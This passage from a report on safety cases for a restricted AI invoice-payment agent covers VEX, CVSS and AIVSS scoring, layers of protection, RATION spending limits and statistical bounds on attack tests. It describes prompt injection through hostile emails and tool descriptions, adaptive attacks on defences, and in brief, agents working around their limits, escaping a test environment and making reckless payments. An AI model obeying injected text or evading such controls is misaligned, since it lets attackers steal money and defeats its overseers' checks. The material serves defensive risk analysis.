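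| An adversary cannot control the vulnerable code | The network ports an attack needs are off, and the user can't turn them on | For prompt injection, only if no outsider's text reaches the model. For recklessness, no, because it needs no adversary |
| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in firewall blocks the attack | For a specific harm, if the harness makes it impossible |

Removing a tool doesn't remove the flawed component, which is the model. Inline mitigation is the closest match to a restricted agent. CISA requires that the protection be built in, that attackers be unable to subvert it, that users be unable to configure or disable it, and that it completely prevent exploitation by known methods. The check on payees could meet that standard for payments to unknown accounts if staff can't switch it off. An approval gate doesn't meet it, because a person can approve a bad payment.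 ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode on a personal account doesn't either, because the user can disable it for a chat.

A VEX statement covers a flaw in a whole product, but the invoice company can rule out only some of the flaw's harms. A hijacked agent can still delay a payment, so the company should report the status as "affected" and list what the restrictions prevent.

VEX also requires less than a safety case. The supplier gives a claim and a label for the argument but needn't attach evidence, and CISA leaves readers to decide whether to accept the claim. The guidance excludes chains of attacks that involve future or unknown risks. That is a large gap for agents because prompt injection often does harm by combining with something else, such as a permission that nobody noticed. CISA has since moved the document to its archive of material that may be out of date. According to Docker's *Vulnerability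 Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, the industry standards CSAF and CycloneDX now provide the main definitions of VEX.

### What must reopen the argument

A safety case for a restricted agent should name the events that would make it invalid. The external reviewers wanted Google DeepMind's case to explain what observed behaviour would do so. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating their checklist at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when an inbox starts to receive more confidential mail. For the invoice agent, five events should reopen the argument:

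| Event | What it puts in doubt | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new tool | The list of harms, and the claim that no other tool gives the same power | Repeat the hazard analysis with the new tool included |
| A wider permission | The status of each harm it touches | Reclassify those harms and test the new limit |
| A model update | Isolation, approvals and anything else that depends on the model's skill | Repeat those tests with the new model |
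| A new account of the flaw | The assumption about what an attacker can do | Go through every claim again |
| The expiry date | Everything, because small changes may have gone unnoticed | Repeat all the tests and set a new date |

New information about the flaw can undermine the safety case even when the company's configuration has not changed. Suppose the company limits each session to one supplier to prevent leaks, and the developer then discloses that injected text can persist in the agent's memory from one session to the next. The limit would no longer prevent leaks, because a hostile email in one supplier's session could affect the next supplier's. Someone therefore has to follow the developer's announcements.

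A safety case's expiry date works best if the harness enforces it. If nobody has renewed the case by then, the harness can withdraw `pay_supplier` and leave the agent to prepare payments for a person to make. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults and gives the accounts department a reason to finish the review on time.

### If a more capable model finds new uses for the remaining tools

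One objection is that the list of harms covers only what people could imagine a model doing, and a more capable model may find others. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that access to tools led to safety failures in models that had followed the rules in text-only tests, and that some agents devised ways around their limits that took several steps. Stix and colleagues think much more advanced systems might get around restrictions in ways nobody can foresee. The escape of OpenAI's models from their test environment was an early example.

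The best reply is to rely on restrictions whose strength doesn't depend on the model's skill. For example, when the harness checks an account number against the ledger, the result is the same however intelligent the model is. A cap on total payments also limits harms that nobody listed.

Isolation and approval are less secure, because a model that is better at hacking may escape the machine that runs its code, and a more persuasive one may persuade the clerk. The company should mark claims about both as dependent on the model's abilities. It could also replace `run_code` with a narrow tool that reads spreadsheets and adds up line items. The agent would handle unusual invoices worse, but the company would no longer have to argue that a capable model can't escape a machine on which it can run any program.

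This reply works for harms that have to go through a simple check. It works less well for an agent that needs broad tools for its job, such as a coding agent, and its safety case may have to expire with each new model.

### If staff turn to unrestricted tools

The other objection is that the safety case could be correct without making the company safer. If the restricted agent is slow or keeps holding payments, a clerk may paste invoices into a personal chatbot or give a browser agent the company's banking password. The safety case would still hold for the invoice agent, but it would cover fewer of the company's invoices over time. Gusto's engineers bypassed permission checks because the prompts were tiresome, so accounts staff might plausibly look for a way around a frustrating agent. Stix and colleagues also expect economic pressure to widen AI systems' access over time.

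The company can respond by restricting how payments are made as well as what the agent can do. If the bank accepts routine supplier payments only from the harness, and requires a person with a physical security key to confirm any others, an unapproved agent can't pay anyone by itself, even with the clerk's password. It could still fool the clerk into confirming a payment.

This does not stop a clerk from pasting confidential invoices into another service, so the company would need separate controls on that data. It should also make the approved route convenient enough to use, for example by approving or rejecting held payments within an hour. The safety case's owner can track what share of invoices goes through the agent. If that share falls sharply without a fall in business, staff have probably found another way to do the work, and the company should find out how.

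## Estimating the risk removed and the usefulness lost

A safety case can show that a restriction limits a harm, but not whether that benefit justifies the work the restriction prevents. To decide, the invoice company has to estimate how much money each restriction would save in a year and how much extra work it would create. Several of the numbers will be guesses, but even a rough estimate can show which guesses could change the decision.

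### The expected loss from one route

For a single route from a hostile input to a harm, the expected loss in a year is

expected loss = N × p × q × L,

where N is the number of hostile inputs the agent receives, p is the chance that the model obeys one, q is the chance that the resulting action goes through, and L is the loss each time it does. The company repeats the sum for every route and adds up the results.

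| Measure | Factor it lowers | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting mail only from known suppliers | N | Fewer strangers can send text to the model |
| Retraining the model | p | The model obeys fewer hostile instructions |
| Removing a tool | q | No action that needs the tool can go through |
| Read-only scoping, network limits, checks on payees | q | The harness refuses the calls that break a rule |
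| Approval gates | q | The approver refuses some actions |
| Caps on payments, narrower data access, backups | L | The action goes through but does less damage |

A company that rents its model has little control over p, and an attacker can raise N by sending more email, so the company has the most control over q and L.

The same calculation works for recklessness if N is the number of tasks and p is the chance that the agent acts recklessly on any one of them. Even a tiny p matters when N is large. An agent that handles 10,000 emails a year and makes a reckless payment once in every 5,000 emails will make two such payments a year on average.

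### What each restriction saves the invoice company

This example uses invented figures, apart from the approval rate. The agent receives 10,000 emails a year, each with one invoice, and 10 of them are hostile. The model obeys 20% of the hostile emails, and each theft through `pay_supplier` costs $40,000. With no restrictions, every payment goes through, so the expected loss is

10 × 0.2 × 1 × $40,000 = $80,000 a year.

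The company considers three restrictions. The first is to require approval for every payment. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and if the approver catches the same share of hostile payments, q falls to 0.864 and the loss to $69,120. The second is to limit the total the agent can pay in response to one email to $2,000. Two thefts a year would still succeed, but they would cost $4,000 in total. The third is to remove `pay_supplier`, which prevents any loss by this route, although a hijacked agent could still do harm in other ways.

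A clerk has to make the payments that the agent can't. Each takes three minutes, which costs $2.50 at $50 an hour. Removing the tool would send all 10,000 invoices to the clerk, at a cost of $25,000. If 1,500 of them are for more than $2,000, the $2,000 limit would cost $3,750.

| Choice | Expected theft | Extra labour | Total for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
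| Approval of every payment | $69,120 | Left out | At least $69,120 |
| $2,000 limit per email | $4,000 | $3,750 | $7,750 |
| Removing `pay_supplier` | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The limit is the better choice here, since removal would cost another $21,250 in labour to prevent the last $4,000 of theft. But this is true only if the clerk relies on the company's own purchase orders when paying the larger invoices. If the clerk approves whatever the agent requests, a hijacked agent can request the full $40,000, and the limit is little better than the approval gate.

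The company probably knows least about the attack rate, so it helps to find the rates at which the decision changes. Without restrictions, each hostile email costs $8,000 on average, so removing the tool saves money compared with doing nothing only if the company receives more than about three hostile emails a year ($25,000 ÷ $8,000 = 3.1). The limit saves $7,600 per hostile email, so it pays for itself at one hostile email every two years. Removal becomes cheaper than the limit only above about 53 hostile emails a year.

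The 20% is also doubtful, because an attacker who finds wording that works can keep using it. If the model obeyed all ten hostile emails, the company would lose $400,000 without restrictions. With the limit, it would lose $20,000 and spend $3,750 on labour, a total of $23,750, which is still slightly less than the cost of removal. The choice between the limit and removal therefore doesn't depend much on how well the model resists attacks, at least at ten hostile emails a year.

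The 13.6% comes from people reviewing coding commands, and a clerk may be much better at spotting a strange payment. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where unsafe requests were unusually common, participants with the best screen refused about 76% of them. That rate would leave a loss of about $19,400. For an approval gate to match the limit, the approver would have to catch about 90% of hostile payments and spend no time reviewing them.

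Labour is also an incomplete measure of lost usefulness. For example, a supplier who waits a week for the clerk may withdraw a discount. A benchmark result, such as the 24.5-point drop in utility in the network isolation trials, can't be converted into a monetary cost until someone works out which tasks failed and what it costs to do them another way.

### Credit in a severity score

Security teams usually report a flaw with a standard score instead of an expected loss. The most common is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams, defines it in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The supplier publishes a base score that assumes a reasonable worst case. The deployer can then replace parts of that score with "modified" values, known as environmental metrics, to reflect its own compensating controls. The deployer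 has to do this itself because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only base scores.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* works through a flaw with a base score of 9.3 that gives an attacker complete control of a network device. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and further controls on who can reach it and how lower the score to 5.4. Adding only spare capacity, which keeps a service running if one machine fails, then lowers the score from 5.4 to 5.3. If the data is already encrypted and the file system is already read-only, adding spare capacity lowers it from 4.4 to 1.0. A company therefore can't judge a restriction's value by how much it lowers the score, because that depends on which other controls are in place.

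CVSS also doesn't measure how well an approval gate works. An attack that needs someone to accept a prompt gets the "active" value for user interaction, which lowers the score, but the value is the same whether the approver catches 13.6% of bad requests or 99%. A payment limit could justify changing the integrity impact from "high" to "low", but a $2,000 limit and a $200 limit would both be "low", and monetary loss is outside the scope of CVSS.

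FIRST recommends checking that a control works before giving credit for it, but doesn't list which control justifies which change, so the deployer and perhaps its auditor must decide. CVSS can help a company decide which of a hundred flaws to deal with first, but it is little help in choosing between two restrictions on one agent.

OWASP has adapted CVSS for agents in its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. It adds an uplift to the CVSS base score B for the ways in which an agent can make a flaw worse:

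AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M.

F is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Read-only tools score 0, tightly limited ones 0.5, and broad, powerful ones 1. T reflects whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and is 0.97 by default. M is 1 for weak or missing mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones, which must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable.

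Suppose the invoice agent's flaw has a base score of 8.0 and its ten factors add up to 6. With no mitigation, the AIVSS score is 9.2, which is "critical". Removing every tool that can change anything would cut the tools factor from 1 to 0 but lower the score only to 9.0. The mitigation term, M, has a larger effect, since strong mitigations with the original tools give a score of 6.1, or "medium". The formula allows an assessor to count the same restriction in both the tools factor and M.

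The floor of 0.67 means no restriction can lower a score by more than a third, even one that makes the harm impossible. OWASP justifies the floor by arguing that no mitigation can eliminate the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. This is reasonable for an agent as a whole, but too pessimistic for a specific harm that the harness blocks. OWASP calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

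AIVSS scores are also ordinal. They rank flaws but don't measure how far apart they are, so a fall from 9.2 to 6.1 doesn't mean that the expected loss has fallen by a third. OWASP's advice on how to respond to the scores may be more useful than the scores themselves. When a flaw has a low base score but a high AIVSS score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools and autonomy, because patching the flaw would leave most of the risk in place.

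### Multiplying layers of protection

Chemical plants use a method that is closer to the basic sum. Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with how often a triggering event happens and multiplies it by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed:

frequency of harm = frequency of the trigger × P₁ × P₂ × …

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) gives an order-of-magnitude estimate, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell were among the method's originators, and much of the paper is about how companies misuse LOPA.

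*LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives a safeguard credit only if it would prevent the harm, an auditor can check it, and it is independent of both the trigger and the other safeguards. The process-safety firm Primatech points out that the same safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. For example, the check on payees counts as a safeguard against payments to a stranger's account, but not against a false invoice from a listed supplier.

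Independence between the safeguards matters most, because multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong answer without it. Suppose the invoice agent tries to pay a stranger twice a year. The harness's payee check fails one time in 100, and a separate list of approved payees at the bank fails one time in 10. If the two are independent, a theft gets through about once in 500 years (2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year). But if the bank's list is a copy of the company's ledger, an account that someone wrongly adds to the ledger gets past both. If every failure of the payee check happens that way, the bank's list stops none of the thefts that the check misses, and the company should expect one about every 50 years.

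The mistakes of approvers and reviewing models aren't independent either. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, so people tended to miss the same commands as the model. The gap might be much wider if the reviewing model is the same as the agent's model and receives the same hostile text.

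Bridges and colleagues give two rules that apply almost directly to agents. First, an analyst can't count the same work group twice in one scenario, so a second approval from the same accounts team gets no extra credit. Second, an analyst can't claim more risk reduction by splitting one safety system into two when both halves depend on the same controller. A payment limit and a payee check that run in the same harness should therefore count as one layer, because one bad update could disable both. A spending limit set at the bank would be a better second layer.

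They also insist on counting anything that could stop a layer from working as part of that layer. A pressure relief valve may fail only 0.1% to 2% of the time. But several companies found that workers had left a shut-off valve next to it closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even with a tag saying it should be open. The committee writing the industry's guidelines therefore decided that a plant should assume a 10% failure rate for such a system until it can prove a lower rate or install something more reliable. In the same way, someone might switch off the invoice agent's payee check to get an urgent bill paid. Even if the check's code never fails, the company should give it credit only for the share of the time that it is on.

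Finally, a plant has to test its human responses as well as its equipment, but most companies that Bridges and colleagues deal with don't test the human responses. The invoice company can measure its own approval rate with the fake payment requests it inserts, which would be a much better input than 13.6%.

### Limits on the risk that builds up during a task

The $2,000 limit works only if the harness keeps a running total of the payments made in response to each email. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that keeps such totals for agents in general. In one of its examples, an injected log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline.

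RATION builds a policy before each task begins. A model reads the user's request and extracts any limits in it, such as a named recipient, at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. The system also uses past runs of similar tasks to find which tools were used and how many calls, changes and tokens were needed. By default, it sets a threshold for each of these counts at the 95th percentile of those runs. Ordinary software then checks every call and blocks any that breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool not listed in the policy. If a call would exceed a threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

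On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Du and colleagues added these controls one at a time:

| Controls in force | Attack success | Attack-free tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Limits on single actions, from the user's request | 22.4% | 65.0% |
| Limits on totals as well | 9.1% | 65.0% |
| A list of permitted tools as well | 5.9% | 70.0% |
| Thresholds from past runs as well | 1.4% | 63.3% |

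The changes in completed tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Limits on totals stopped more than half of the attacks that got past the limits on single actions, without measurably reducing the number of completed tasks. They helped less on the telecoms part of DTap, a harder benchmark, where attack success fell only from 17.2% to 14.7%. Across the whole of DTap, the full system reduced attack success from 38.7% to 16.5%, which still leaves a good deal of risk.

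Each time the software intervenes, it raises the threshold set from past runs to 1.5 times its previous value, so after five interventions the agent has more than seven times its original allowance. That suits an agent with an unusually long task, but a payment limit shouldn't rise this way. The totals also reset with each task, so an attacker who faces a limit of $2,000 per email can send more emails. In the invoice example, 200 hostile emails a year would bring the expected theft back to $80,000. The company therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit across all tasks.

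### How little a clean test proves

If the company tests its agent and no attack succeeds, it may be tempted to set the chance of success to zero. Suppose each attack really succeeds with probability r. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

For the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 0.4%. A true rate that high would still be just about consistent with seeing no successes in 720 attempts. To bring the bound below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success.

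The attempts also have to be independent, and repeats of the same attack usually aren't. Suppose the 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the other nine runs add almost no information, so the test effectively has only 72 independent trials and the bound rises to about 4%. The correct bound is probably between that and the bound for 720 independent attempts. But when every attempt fails, the results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate how similar the repeats are.

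This difference could change the company's decision. Suppose the same test result applied to the invoice agent, and the bound replaced p × q in the basic sum. With ten hostile emails a year and $40,000 at stake each time, a success rate of 0.4% means an expected loss of about $1,700 a year. The $2,000 limit would cost more in labour than it saved. At 4%, the expected loss is about $16,000, and the limit is clearly worth having.

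Even the 4% bound assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test. It applies to the average success rate of attacks drawn from the same pool, but an attacker looks for one that works and then reuses it. If one wording in a thousand succeeds, a test of 720 random wordings has about an even chance of missing it. Rehberger's attack on auto mode reportedly succeeded 80% of the time, far above either bound. An attacker can also try more than once. Someone who sends 1,000 different emails, each with a 0.4% chance of success, will almost certainly succeed at least once.

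Du and colleagues measured how much a defence can weaken when attacks are adapted to it. On the telecoms tasks, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 42.3% of the time against an undefended agent and 6.4% of the time against RATION. They then used a search program that repeatedly improved its attacks using information about how RATION worked. The new attacks succeeded about as often as before against the undefended agent (42.2%), but their success rate against RATION was 15.7%. Most of the successes against RATION came from hostile text in tool descriptions, which its design had assumed were trustworthy. When the researchers restored the trusted descriptions before each run, the search program's success rate fell to 1.2%, though that figure covers only the attacks they tried.

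These doubts apply much less to tests of a fixed rule like the $2,000 limit, because better wording won't raise it. The company can learn a lot from a few calls just below and just above the limit, and from several small payments that add up to more than $2,000.
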